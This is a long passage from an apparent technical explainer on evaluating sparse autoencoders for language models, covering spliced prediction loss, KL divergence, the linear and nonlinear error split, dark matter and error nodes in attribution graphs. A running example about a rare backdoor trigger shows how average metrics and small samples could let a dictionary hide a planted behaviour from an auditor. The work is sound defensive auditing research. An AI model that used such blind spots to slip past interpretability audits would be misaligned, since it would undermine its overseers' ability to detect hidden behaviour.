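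An intervention test has to include the right inputs. A backdoor trigger's direction has almost no variance in ordinary text, and removing it there would change nothing, just as removing noise would. Adding it could reveal the hidden behaviour, but only if researchers had already chosen it as a candidate. Lampinen and colleagues point out that researchers usually choose candidates with tools such as principal components, regression and clustering, which favour strong signals. They call the likely result a "streetlight effect", in which researchers study what is easiest to detect. A successful intervention confirms that one direction matters, but it can also make that direction look like the only one that does, because a strong enough push overwhelms the effects of any others.

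## Prediction loss after the reconstruction is put back

Editing one direction at a time tests only directions that someone has already singled out. To test a whole dictionary at once, researchers replace the activation with its reconstruction, which they call splicing, and measure how much worse the model predicts text. This measures reconstruction error by its effect on the model's predictions after passing through the later layers, regardless of the error's size.

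### How splicing works

*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which proposes an SAE design with fewer parameters, follows a typical procedure. It runs the model three times over the same text:

1. The first run leaves the model untouched and records how well it predicts each next token.
2. The second run replaces the activation at the SAE's layer with its reconstruction, at every token, and lets the later layers proceed as usual.
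3. The third run replaces the activation with a vector of zeros, which shows how bad the predictions get when the layer passes nothing on.

The standard measure of prediction is cross-entropy loss. If the model gave probability $q$ to the token that came next, its loss on that token is $-\ln q$ nats, and these losses are averaged over tokens. The rise in cross-entropy is the loss with the reconstruction put back minus the loss with the original activations. A rise of one nat means that the probability of the correct token has typically fallen by a factor of 2.7.

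Some researchers report the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence instead. If the untouched model gives token $t$ the probability $P(t)$ and the spliced model gives it $Q(t)$, the divergence is

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_t P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

The KL divergence between the model's predictions with the original activations and with the reconstruction is zero only when the two sets of predictions are identical. The rise in cross-entropy is a looser test because it depends only on the probability given to the token that came next. It can be zero even if the two runs give every other token a different probability, and it can be negative. *DLM-Scope* (2026) trained SAEs on a diffusion language model, which fills in masked tokens rather than predicting the next one, and found that putting the reconstruction back at some early layers lowered the model's loss.

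*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) combines the three losses into a score called loss recovered:

$$\text{loss recovered} = 1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{spliced}} - \text{CE}_{\text{untouched}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{deleted}} - \text{CE}_{\text{untouched}}}$$

A perfect dictionary scores 100%, and one that always outputs zeros scores 0%.

### A flattering baseline

Suppose a model's loss is 2 nats normally, 3 nats with the reconstruction spliced in, and 13 nats with the activation deleted. The score is $1 - 1/11$, or about 91%. But the reconstruction does a lot of damage, typically cutting the correct token's probability to little more than a third of what it was. The score is high only because deleting the residual stream discards everything the earlier layers computed, which raises the loss far more than splicing does.

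The same effect appears in Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k*, a page of test results for one of the original Gemma Scope SAEs. It lists a loss of 2.94 with the activations untouched, 3.05 with the reconstruction spliced in and 12.44 with the activations deleted, for a score of 0.99. Guessing uniformly among Gemma's roughly 256,000 possible tokens would give a loss of about 12.45, so the deletion baseline is about as bad as random guessing. The same SAE explains only 75% of the variance. Differences near the top of the scale are also easy to underrate, since a fall from 0.99 to 0.98 means that the increase in loss has doubled.

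One response is to use a less extreme baseline. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the activation with the batch average instead of zeros, on the grounds that zeros give the later layers inputs they never normally receive, which exaggerates the damage. If the average gave a loss of 7 in the invented case above, the score would drop to 80%. This may not help much in a model with a dominant first principal component. Setting that component alone to its mean was disastrous for Qwen-2.5-7B, so restoring the model's attention sinks could still account for much of a dictionary's score.

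### Lost compute and plain nats

In 2024, Gao and colleagues proposed measuring the damage by how much pretraining compute would produce a language model with the same loss as the spliced one. GPT-4 with their 16-million-latent SAE spliced in matched the loss of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute, although the same SAE scored 98.2% on loss recovered.

Converting an increase in loss into compute accounts for the model's original loss. Added compute reduces loss more slowly in better models, so half a nat represents far more compute for a model with a loss of 1.5 than for one with a loss of 4.5. But the conversion requires a reliable curve of loss against compute for that model, which outside researchers rarely have.

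Recent releases often report the rise in loss directly. McDougall and colleagues give it alongside FVU for Gemma Scope 2, and *DLM-Scope* pairs it with variance explained. Some papers still report loss recovered with the zero baseline, including *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*. To work out the rise from that score, a reader also needs the loss with the activations untouched and the loss with them deleted.

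### Are SAE errors worse than random ones?

In March 2024, Wes Gurnee reported that SAE errors harmed a model's predictions more than random errors of the same size. Gurnee replaced residual-stream activations in GPT-2 small with their SAE reconstructions, and then with random points at the same distance from the originals. The reconstructions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random points and raised loss about two to four times as much. For SAEs trained on attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. The gap persisted when Gurnee replaced the activation at a single token, so it did not come from errors compounding across a passage.

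If this result held up, a dictionary would be leaving out things the model particularly relies on. But the comparison may have been unfair, because activations vary much more in some directions than in others. A direction chosen uniformly at random mostly points where they hardly vary, and the later layers probably respond little to changes there.

As a more realistic alternative, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) moved each original activation towards a random one drawn from a distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, found a flaw in this too, because moving towards another point also subtracts part of the original activation, which itself has a large effect. They instead moved the original activation along the difference between two random activations with realistic covariance, or between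 two real activations from other text.

Most of the gap disappeared against these baselines. At layer 6 of GPT-2 small, SAEs with a range of L0 values produced nearly the same KL divergence as the realistic random errors. The match was worse at some other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim don't explain why. Heimersheim also added a note to the earlier post expressing less confidence in its findings about sensitive directions.

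Lee and Heimersheim confirmed Gurnee's finding that SAE errors are much more harmful than uniformly random errors of equal length. Gurnee's word for these errors, "pathological", now seems too strong. A better reading is that they lie largely along directions in which real activations vary, many of which the model uses. This is still a reason not to treat the error as harmless noise. Engels and colleagues found that both the part of the error that is linearly predictable from the activation and the remainder add to the loss.

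### Weighting directions by use

Splicing corrects the main fault of variance explained, which is based on squared error and so treats all errors of the same length alike, whatever their direction. Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024), in *Features that Make a Difference*, disturbed activations in GPT-2 and found only a weak correlation between the length of a disturbance and its effect on the loss. For a given length, the effect could vary by as much as three orders of magnitude depending on the direction.

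The dictionaries that Delisle and Tan trained on models with massive activations show the same correction. The table gives the variance each dictionary explained and the rise in loss when its reconstruction is spliced into the model, with and without their bypass.

| Model | Variance explained | Rise in loss (nats) | Rise with bypass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.96% | 0.115 | 0.065 |
| GPT-2 | 99.6% | 0.081 | 0.074 |
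| Llama-3.1-8B | 99.2% | 0.089 | 0.086 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 99.1% | 0.108 | 0.097 |
| Pythia-70M | 98.0% | 0.176 | 0.175 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.3% | 0.080 | 0.078 |

Gemma-2-9B's dictionary explains the least variance but also raises the loss the least. Losses in nats aren't quite comparable across models, so the Qwen row on its own is better evidence. In that row, the bypass cut the rise in loss by 44% but would have changed variance explained by only about a hundredth of a percentage point.

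Squared error predicts the rise in loss better when the dictionaries being compared differ in fewer ways. Gao and colleagues found that when they held L0 fixed and varied only the width, the rise in loss followed a clean power law in the squared error. The relationship changed between SAE designs, and TopK SAEs raised the loss less than others at the same squared error. It also depends on where in the model the SAE sits. McDougall and colleagues found similar FVU at all three sites they trained on, but consistently larger rises in loss for the residual stream than for the outputs of attention and MLP sublayers. This makes sense because replacing the residual stream replaces the accumulated output of every earlier layer.

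### What the average still hides

Suppose a dictionary omits a feature that is present on a share $p$ of tokens, and the omission raises the loss by $\delta$ nats on each of those tokens. Ignoring interactions with other errors, the omission adds $p\,\delta$ to the average loss, whereas it added $p\,a^2$ to the squared error, where $a$ is the feature's magnitude. Splicing therefore weights the omission by its effect on prediction instead of by the feature's magnitude. This is an improvement for faint features, but the measured loss still scales with how often the feature is present.

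In the running example, suppose the trigger makes the model nearly certain of one next token, and that without the trigger component the model gives this token a probability of 0.7%. If the text continues with that token, omitting the component raises the loss there by about 5 nats. Averaged over a million tokens, the increase is about $5\times10^{-6}$ nats per token.

A typical rise in loss in the table above is about 0.1 nats, so the trigger accounts for one part in 20,000 of it. This is 40 times the trigger's share of an FVU of 0.2, which was one part in 800,000, but it is still far too small to notice. Neuronpedia's score for the Gemma SAE is rounded in steps of 0.01, and each step corresponds to 0.095 nats, or 19,000 times the effect of the trigger.

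Here too, a small sample is likely to miss the trigger entirely. The chance of including it at least once is about 12% for the 128,000 tokens used in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders*, and below 2% for Delisle and Tan's roughly 18,000 predictions per model. Both samples are large enough to estimate an average, which is all that either paper used them for.

KL divergence is never negative, so its average limits how many tokens can have a large divergence. The Gemma SAE's average of 0.10 nats means that at most 2% of tokens can have a divergence of 5 nats or more, which still allows 20,000 such tokens in every million. The average change in cross-entropy sets no such limit, because improvements on some tokens can cancel losses on others.

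Losing the trigger might improve the prediction loss. If the string turns up by accident in a web page and an ordinary sentence follows, the original model assigns high probability to the planted behaviour and predicts the sentence badly. The spliced model has lost the trigger, so it predicts the sentence better. A dictionary can therefore lower its average loss by omitting the trigger, which hides the backdoor. KL divergence would still be large on the token after the trigger, which is a good reason for an auditor to prefer it.

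Next-token loss on web text can also miss damage to safety behaviours unrelated to backdoors. It measures how well the model predicts text written by others, but a direction that represents harmful requests matters mostly when the model has to answer one. If the sample contains few such requests, or if the text goes on to answer them, the loss may not rise when the reconstruction omits that direction. McDougall and colleagues ran their evaluations on text like that used for pretraining unless they noted otherwise. A probe for harmful intent would test more directly whether the reconstruction preserves this information.

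### Training on downstream effects

If the effect on predictions matters most, the dictionary could be trained on it directly. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) did this in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* by replacing the squared error in the SAE's training loss with the KL divergence after splicing. They kept the language model frozen and called the resulting dictionaries end-to-end SAEs.

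On GPT-2 small, these SAEs raised the loss less than 45% as much as ordinary SAEs with the same L0. But they reconstructed later layers' activations much worse, so the model was probably computing similar predictions in a different way. Training runs with different random seeds also learned quite different features. Braun and colleagues fixed most of this by adding a penalty on squared error at all later layers. The table compares three SAEs at layer 6 that raise the loss by similar amounts.

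| Training objective | L0 | Alive latents | Rise in loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 69.4 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| KL divergence | 27.5 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| KL divergence and later-layer error | 36.8 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, got most of the benefit of end-to-end training with less compute. He trained SAEs on squared error as usual, then switched to an equal mix of squared error and KL divergence for the last 25 million tokens. This reduced the rise in prediction loss by 20–50%. On Gemma-2-2B, it matched or beat full end-to-end training in three of four comparisons and did worse only at the lowest L0. McDougall and colleagues applied a similar finetuning step to a few of the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs.

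Olmo and colleagues took a third approach, keeping squared error as the training loss but changing which latents fire. Their gradient SAE is a TopK SAE that selects latents using both their values and the slope of the model's loss along their directions, so a latent with a modest value can be selected if the prediction is sensitive to it. Splicing in the resulting SAEs raised the model's prediction loss slightly less. Adding one of their latents' directions to the activation raised the probability of the tokens associated with that latent, on average, more than five times as much as doing the same with a TopK latent.

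This method relies on the slope being informative, which it may not always be. Heimersheim and Mendel found that rotating a real activation in a random direction barely changed the model's output until the angle reached about 40 degrees. Olmo and colleagues acknowledge that on a plateau like this, the local slope might not show how much a larger change would matter.

### Did rare features fare better?

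In theory, there is little reason to expect that they would. Braun and colleagues define a functionally important feature as one that is important for explaining the model's behaviour on the training distribution, so frequency is part of the definition. The earlier calculation for a dictionary of fixed width still applies, with $\delta$ in place of $a^2$. Giving a latent to a feature that improves predictions by 0.005 nats on one token in 1,000 therefore lowers the average loss as much as giving one to the trigger, which improves them by 5 nats when it appears.

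The indirect evidence is mixed. At an L0 of 32, Olmo and colleagues found that the median latent fired on 0.24% of tokens in their gradient SAE, 0.43% in a TopK SAE and 1.10% in an end-to-end SAE. This suggests that using gradients produces more specific latents and that end-to-end training produces more general ones. However, 0.24% is still 2,400 times the trigger's frequency, and the gradient SAE also had more latents that fired on over 10% of tokens. Olmo and colleagues trained on about 14 million tokens, in which the trigger would have appeared about 14 times.

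The end-to-end SAEs also had fewer alive latents, out of a possible 46,080. If KL training strongly encouraged SAEs to learn rare features, one might expect more of their latents to be alive. This evidence is weak because Braun and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire in 500,000 tokens, and a perfect latent for the trigger would have been counted as dead about 61% of the time.

When Karvonen restricted the finetuning to a rank-2 change in the SAE's weights, he still got more than half of the benefit. A change that small could hardly add separate directions for thousands of missing features, so most of the gain probably comes from correcting an error that many latents share. Correcting that error is useful, but the lower loss is not evidence that the dictionary has become more complete.

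Lower loss also did not reliably make the dictionaries better at other tasks. On SAEBench, finetuning improved single-latent probing for ReLU SAEs but made them worse at removing spurious correlations. TopK SAEs changed little and inconsistently. SAEs trained end-to-end from scratch did notably worse than ordinary ones on several tests despite a similar loss. Karvonen cautions that these tests may favour tidy features over the ones the model uses, so the lower scores could partly be due to the tests.

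Training an SAE on KL divergence also means that the spliced loss is no longer an independent check, as it is for an ordinary SAE, whose training does not optimise it. Braun and colleagues consider the risk of gaming the measure and argue that explaining the model's performance is the right target anyway. This is a fair defence of the training method, but a low spliced loss can no longer reveal failures such as the different internal routes they found.

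### Chosen subsets

The damage from reconstruction can also be measured on particular kinds of text, rather than only averaged over ordinary text. Anders and Bloom (2024) did this in *Examining Language Model Performance with Reconstructed Activations using Sparse Autoencoders*. Their SAEs for GPT-2 small, trained on 128-token passages, performed reasonably up to that length, but beyond it both the squared error and the rise in loss increased sharply, most of all in the early layers. A test that used only passages of up to 128 tokens would have missed this.

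They also tried Lambada, a benchmark in which the model must supply the final word of a passage. The untouched model answered 26.6% of 1,000 questions correctly. Splicing in the SAE at layer 10 or layer 11 raised the average loss by about the same amount, but the one at layer 11 reduced accuracy more. The researchers then sorted the questions into four groups by whether the untouched and spliced models got them right. All four groups had roughly the same distribution of squared error and of change in loss over the passage, so neither measure could be used to identify the questions that the model got wrong only with the SAE spliced in.

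The trigger's omission would be much easier to detect if loss were measured on a subset of text where the trigger is common. If one token in 100 carried the trigger, and the planted behaviour followed, omitting it from the reconstruction would add 0.05 nats to the average loss, or half of a typical rise. Running the same prompts without the trigger would show how much of the damage was specific to it. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger can't build this subset, but broader collections of harmful requests, computer code or text in other languages can still expose features that are common there and rare on the web.

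### The worst tokens

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for could instead inspect the tokens where splicing in the reconstruction changes the model's predictions most. Ranking tokens by KL divergence should work better than ranking them by squared error, because the trigger's token might not stand out in squared error, whereas a divergence of 5 nats is 50 times the Gemma SAE's average.

However, the usual summaries of the tail don't isolate anything as rare as the trigger. Gurnee reported the 99.9th percentile of the KL divergence as well as the mean, but 1,000 of every million tokens lie above that percentile, and at most one of them would be the trigger. An auditor would need to inspect individual tokens and look for recurring strings.

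Gurnee tried something close to this with a sample of 2 million tokens, listing those for which the reconstruction did worst compared with random error. The list showed no obvious pattern, and the gap did not correlate with how common a token was. To reduce noise, the list included only tokens that occurred at least five times. The trigger would have occurred about twice in that sample, so this cutoff would probably have excluded it. A sample several times larger would avoid this problem if the text included the trigger at all.

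## What the unexplained part of activations contains

SAE errors are far from random, although the tokens on Gurnee's list of the worst reconstructions had no obvious pattern. A linear function can predict much of the error on a token from its activation. It is less clear how much of that error consists of rare features. The unexplained part is usually called dark matter, which is confusing because authors use the term for two different things.

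### Two meanings of dark matter

Chris Olah introduced the dark matter metaphor in a short note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), using it for features too rare for a dictionary to resolve. Anthropic's largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet had latents for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, but Claude could also answer questions about the city's small coffee shops and street intersections. Olah estimated that each neighbourhood has at least a hundred such businesses, streets and parks, which suggested at least 100 times as many features, each correspondingly rarer. However, knowledge of a coffee shop does not prove that the model has a separate direction for it. Olah thought dark matter might make up the vast majority of all features, and that it might be effectively impossible to find features below some frequency without far more efficient methods.

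Engels and colleagues use "dark matter" to mean the unexplained variance in activations, whatever its cause, while Olah uses it to mean a number of features. One of these quantities can be enormous while the other is tiny.

Suppose that a model has 1.2 billion features of equal strength, and that a dictionary has learned the 12 million most common, so it lacks 99% of them. If frequency is inversely proportional to rank (Zipf's law), the missing features hold about 21% of the total squared magnitude. Michaud and colleagues estimated from real SAEs that frequency falls faster than this. At the low end of their range, where it falls as the 1.5th power of rank, the missing features hold about 0.02%.

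Someone who confuses the two meanings may think a dictionary is nearly finished because it leaves only 0.02% of the variance unexplained, when it could still lack almost every feature. They may also think a dictionary that leaves 20% unexplained lacks many features, even if most of its error has some other cause.

Olah also remarks in passing that the rare features would be "less important, since they're uncommon". That is reasonable if importance means effect on average loss, but average loss is the wrong standard for an auditor looking for a backdoor.

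### Predicting the error from the activation

To study the error directly, Engels and colleagues took 300 passages of 1,024 tokens from the Pile and discarded the first 200 positions of each, which SAEs reconstruct more easily. This left about 247,000 activations. They fitted linear regressions on 150,000 of these and tested them on the other 97,000, using public SAEs for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

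The first regression predicts the squared length of the error from the activation. It mostly predicted between 70% and 95% of the variation ($R^2$), but less in the first and last few layers. The activation's length, the number of active latents and the model's loss on the token were all much worse predictors, as was the token's identity, except in the first few layers.

Engels and colleagues explain this by supposing that the error is largely a sum of features the SAE has not learned. Let $v$ be such a sum, where the features are perpendicular and each is either absent or present at a fixed strength $s_i$ along a direction $y_i$ of length one. Then a single vector $a$ gives the squared length exactly:

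$$a = \sum_i s_i\,y_i, \qquad a\cdot v = \sum_{i\ \text{present}} s_i^2 = \|v\|^2$$

In the running example, the trigger has strength 5, so it would contribute $5\times5=25$ on its token. The prediction becomes approximate when strengths vary or directions overlap. A high $R^2$ does not prove that features are missing, because the same regression would also do well if the SAE made larger errors on certain subjects, provided that the activation represents the subject linearly.

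The second regression predicts the whole error vector. Its $R^2$ varied much more, from 15% to 72%, and fell as SAEs became wider or used more latents per token. Reconstructions being too short does not fully explain why the error is predictable. Gemma Scope reconstructions are about 10% shorter than the originals, but if the regression were only scaling the activation to correct for this, the predicted error would point in almost the same direction as the activation. The cosine between them was only about 0.5.

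Whatever the second regression fails to predict is the nonlinear error. If $Bx$ is the predicted error (leaving out a constant term), its share of the variance is

$$\text{FVU}_{\text{nonlinear}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}-Bx\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

An SAE with an FVU of 0.20 whose error is half predictable has a nonlinear FVU of 0.10.

Engels and colleagues then tested whether the linear and nonlinear parts of the error differ in kind. They took one SAE whose error divided about equally between the two and trained a new SAE on each part. The SAE trained on nonlinear error left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the SAE trained on linear error, and its latents were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are in the expected direction but small. The nonlinear error is also unlikely to be just noise spread evenly over all directions,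 because the SAE trained on it explained 41% of its variance.

### Why wider dictionaries fail on the same tokens

At a fixed L0, the nonlinear FVU in the middle layers of both Gemma models stayed roughly constant as SAEs became wider. It fell somewhat with width at other layers, but few SAEs were available to check there. Using more latents per token lowered it at every layer.

To account for this, Engels and colleagues write the error of an SAE that has learned the $m$ most common features as a sum of three terms:

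$$x-\hat{x} = \sum_{i>m} w_i\,y_i + \text{Dense}(x) + \text{Introduced}(x)$$

The sum covers the features without a latent, where $w_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on this token. Dense($x$) is anything in the activation that a few directions cannot represent, such as noise. Introduced($x$) is the SAE's own error on features it has learned, such as when a latent has a slightly wrong direction or value. A wider dictionary leaves fewer features in the sum but barely changes the other two terms. If the features without a latent are mostly linearly predictable and the introduced error mostly is not, the linear error shrinks with width while the nonlinear error stays about the same.

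They do not derive why the introduced error stays constant. A plausible reason is that at a fixed L0, about the same number of latents fire on each token regardless of dictionary size, so the SAE has about the same number of chances to get a value wrong.

Choosing latents better hardly reduces the nonlinear part of the error. Engels and colleagues kept the dictionaries fixed but replaced their encoders with gradient pursuit, a slower search for the best latents to use on each token. Total FVU fell by 3–5%, but the nonlinear FVU barely changed. Poor latent selection therefore seems to explain little of the nonlinear error, and the dictionary's directions may be a larger cause.

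The same equation explains why SAEs of different widths reconstruct the same tokens poorly. Engels and colleagues predicted a larger SAE's squared error on each token by multiplying a smaller SAE's squared error by a single constant. The predictions were accurate, though less so when the widths were further apart. Once a dictionary has tens of thousands of latents, the dense and introduced terms make up much of the error, and they depend on the token more than on the width.

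To estimate how much of the error more width could remove, they took SAEs with an L0 of about 60 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and fitted a curve of FVU against width. The curve levels off above the nonlinear error. This divides the FVU into three:

- **Absent features** are the part that the curve predicts a wide enough dictionary would eliminate.
- **Linear error** is the predictable part that would remain at any width.
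- **Nonlinear error** is the part that the regression cannot predict.

The split between absent features and linear error is the least certain part of the breakdown, because it depends on extrapolating far beyond the widths anyone had trained.

Engels and colleagues added only the linear or only the nonlinear part of the SAE's error back to the reconstruction before splicing it into the model. Each part recovered lost prediction accuracy roughly in proportion to its size, with perhaps slightly more for the linear part. This result doesn't establish that the nonlinear error contains information missing from the dictionary, because correcting a mistake introduced by the SAE would also improve the predictions.

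### What the split can show about rare features

The shrinking linear part is good evidence that wider dictionaries pick up structure that narrower ones miss. But the experiment provides almost no evidence about anything as rare as the trigger, because a sample of 247,000 activations has only about a 22% chance of containing a trigger that occurs once per million tokens, and the 150,000 used for fitting have about a 14% chance.

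If the trigger appeared only in the test sample, the regression would have learned nothing about its direction. A standard fit would then predict no error along that direction, and the trigger's whole component would count as nonlinear error, even though the trigger is a perfectly linear feature. "Nonlinear error" in this sense means only error that a regression on a particular sample did not predict.

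Engels and colleagues tested their split on artificial data, with mixed results. In one test, they treated an SAE's reconstructions as the original activations, removed latents from the dictionary and added known amounts of noise. The estimated dense error correlated at 0.98 with the noise added to the activations, and the estimated introduced error correlated at 0.90 with the noise added to the reconstructions.

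In the other test, each artificial activation was a sparse sum of directions drawn from a set of 100,000 random directions in 4,000 dimensions, whose frequencies followed a power law. The test simulated an SAE by leaving out some of the directions, and it added no noise. The estimated nonlinear error should have stayed flat as more directions were left out, but it rose and then fell, so missing linear features alone were enough to produce apparent nonlinear error.

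They attribute this failure to the random directions, which other work had found to be a poor substitute for real features. That may be right, but crowding could also explain it. The failed test has 25 directions per dimension, compared with about five in the other test, and a real model with very many rare features would be even more crowded. In such a space, a linear map cannot separate the absent features from the learned ones, so some of the constant nonlinear error could still consist of rare features.

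### Five possible sources of the error

The unexplained part of activations could contain rare features missing from the dictionary, curved features, dense signals, mistakes made by the SAE and noise. It probably contains some of each. The table shows where in the split each source should mostly appear and how it should change with a wider dictionary at a fixed L0.

| Source | Mostly appears as | Effect of more width |
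|---|---|---|
| Missing rare features | Linear error, if the sample contains them and they overlap little | Shrinks |
| Curved features | Nonlinear error | Shrinks if they receive more latents |
| Dense signals | Linear error | Changes little |
| Mistakes made by the SAE | Nonlinear error | Changes little |
| Noise in the activations | Linear error | Changes little |

The coverage results for Claude 3 Sonnet are still the most direct evidence that dictionaries omit rare features, but they do not measure how much of the error those features cause. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) comes closer to measuring this by comparing SAEs trained on clinical text with the general-purpose Gemma Scope SAEs, both for Gemma 2 9B. The clinical SAEs left less error, and a smaller share of it was linearly predictable, as one would expect if the general SAEs had omitted medical features that are rare in ordinary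 text but common in clinical notes. A feature must be fairly common in the clinical text to affect the average, so the comparison provides little evidence about features that are rare everywhere.

Curved features can leave error even when they are common and have many latents. If a feature's values lie on a circle covered by ten evenly spaced latents, and only the nearest latent is active at a time, the reconstruction misses 3.2% of the feature's squared length on average. A linear map could predict only about 3% of that error, so Engels and colleagues' method would classify almost all of it as nonlinear. With twenty latents, the error would fall to 0.8%.

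Bhalla and colleagues provide the best evidence that such shapes affect a model's behavior. In Llama 3.1 8B, they moved activations gradually from the average for one day of the week to the average for the next, and the probabilities of the model's answers changed smoothly. But they did not measure what share of the total error comes from curved features. If that share were large, and wider dictionaries gave these features more latents, the nonlinear error should fall as width increases, but it didn't in the middle layers of the Gemma models.

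Some signals are present on so many tokens that a sparse code is a poor fit for them. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo et al., 2025) studies latents that fire on more than 10% of tokens. Many come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Sun and colleagues propose that the SAE needs both latents to cover the two directions along a single line, because a latent's value cannot be negative. Gao and colleagues had conjectured that such pairs were a symptom of failed optimisation, with one latent cancelling spurious activity in the other.

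Researchers tested whether the dense latents reflect something in the model. They removed the directions these latents span from the activations at layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B and trained a new SAE on the rest. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents, which did not happen when they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary latents. Some of the dense latents track the token's position in a sentence or paragraph, and others track the first letter of the next word. One pair has little direct effect on which token the model predicts but affects how confident the prediction is, so it could easily be mistaken for noise.

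Sun and colleagues explained fewer than half of the dense latents and did not measure how much of the SAE error is dense. An observation by Gao and colleagues suggests how dense signal could end up in the error. In GPT-2 small, the two densest latents tracked how early or late a token was in the text. They seemed to be active less often than they should have been, probably because TopK cut off their lower values. Whatever TopK cuts off becomes part of the error unless other latents make up for it.

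The evidence that the SAE itself makes mistakes is mostly indirect, consisting of the constant nonlinear error and the success of one of the two artificial tests. The artificial data of Korznikov and colleagues offer some support, since missing features could not account for most of the variance that their TopK SAEs failed to explain.

Leaving out the part of activations that an SAE fails to reconstruct raises prediction loss. This is evidence that the error is not mainly noise, which would not need to be reconstructed, because removing a component that the model ignores should not affect the loss. According to Engels and colleagues, Gao and colleagues found that SAE error levels off above zero as width grows, and speculated that activations contain a denser component such as Gaussian noise. In Anthropic's notes, Olah cautions that the small components of a curved feature may look like noise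 but be essential to keeping its values the right distance apart.

Evidence for unimportant variance is better in the outputs of MLP sublayers, which process each token separately using units called neurons. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) kept only the most active neurons on each token and applied a learned linear correction to the result. In Gemma 3 4B and other models, this replacement had a much higher FVU than a transcoder but a lower KL divergence from the original model. They conclude that some of the structure transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the researchers trained the correction partly on KL divergence.

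Although the neurons preserved the model's predictions better than the transcoder latents did, almost none were specific to the rare phrases that Shabalin and Piotrowski tested. For each of 1,500 two-word phrases, they chose the best neuron and the best transcoder latent for detecting it, then looked at the text that activated each most strongly. The latent fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, and the neuron in almost none. Some of the variance that seems irrelevant on average may therefore belong to features that matter only occasionally.

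### Error nodes in circuit studies

Researchers who trace a model's computation cannot ignore the error, because the model may produce a different output without it. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) wrote each activation as the exact sum of the reconstruction and the error, and treated the error as a node in the circuit alongside the latents. They trained SAEs on the residual stream and on the attention and MLP outputs of Pythia-70M. The errors accounted for 1–15% of the variance.

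They then looked for the nodes that make the model choose the right verb form, such as "is" after "the teacher" and "are" after "the teachers". Fewer than 100 nodes explained most of the model's performance. When they removed the error nodes from the residual stream, performance collapsed, and adding more latents could not fully restore it. Removing the error nodes for the attention and MLP outputs did less damage. *RelP* (2025), which estimates each node's effect differently, reports the same pattern.

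Subject-verb agreement is a very common linguistic feature, so rare features are unlikely to explain the collapse. The collapse fits better with mistakes on common features or with dense signals. Marks and colleagues observed that error nodes had a smaller share of the total effect in circuits from better SAEs, and suggested using this share to measure SAE quality.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to larger models at Anthropic, using cross-layer transcoders, whose latents read from the residual stream at one layer and help reconstruct the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest dictionary for an 18-layer model had 10 million latents and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A dictionary of 30 million latents for Claude 3.5 Haiku had an error of 21.7%. When only these reconstructions replaced the 18-layer model's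 MLPs, its top prediction matched the original model's on half of a set of test prompts, selected from those the original model got right with less than 80% confidence.

To explain a particular output exactly, researchers add the missing error back at every layer and token. They also hold the attention patterns fixed, which makes the influence of one node on another linear. This produces an attribution graph, which shows how the input tokens and active latents lead to the output. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* points out that the corrected model behaves identically to the original only on that one input, because the errors are specific to it. Error nodes influence other nodes in the graph but have no incoming connections, so researchers cannot trace an effect back past one.

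### How much influence passes through error nodes

Ameisen and colleagues measure this with two scores. Both use the absolute strength of every connection, scaled so that the strengths into each node add up to one.

The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that traces back to input tokens rather than error nodes. This equals the fraction of random walks backwards from the output that end at a token rather than an error node, where each step follows an incoming connection with a probability equal to its strength. The completeness score, which is more lenient, is the average share of each node's inputs that does not come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence on the output.

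On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model had a completeness score of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. Separate transcoders for each layer scored 0.78 on completeness but only 0.37 on replacement. Small gaps accumulate along a path, so if error nodes supply a fifth of the inputs at every step, 64% of the influence remains after two steps back and 51% after three. Cross-layer transcoders do better partly because their paths are shorter.

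*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports similar figures for a newer model, Qwen3-8B-Base. The best transcoder had a replacement score of 0.617 and a completeness score of 0.902 over 100 prompts. By the replacement score, about 38% of the influence on the output traced back to error nodes, although the transcoder left only 27% of the variance unexplained. That 27% is an average over layers that differ widely. In a version that gave every layer the same number of active latents, the unexplained variance was below 4% in the last layer and above 40% in several middle ones.

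These scores are not exact shares of the model's computation. They leave out how the model decides where to attend, and because they use absolute strengths, two opposing influences both count in full even if they cancel. A high score also doesn't guarantee understanding. Shabalin and Piotrowski note that a graph made from all of a model's MLP neurons, with nothing removed, has a perfect replacement score of 1.0. Even an exact match on the output doesn't show that the graph has the right mechanism, because the added errors are constants. If a researcher changes an early latent, the errors would change in the real model but stay the same in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found that the effects of such changes in the two were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged significantly over further layers.

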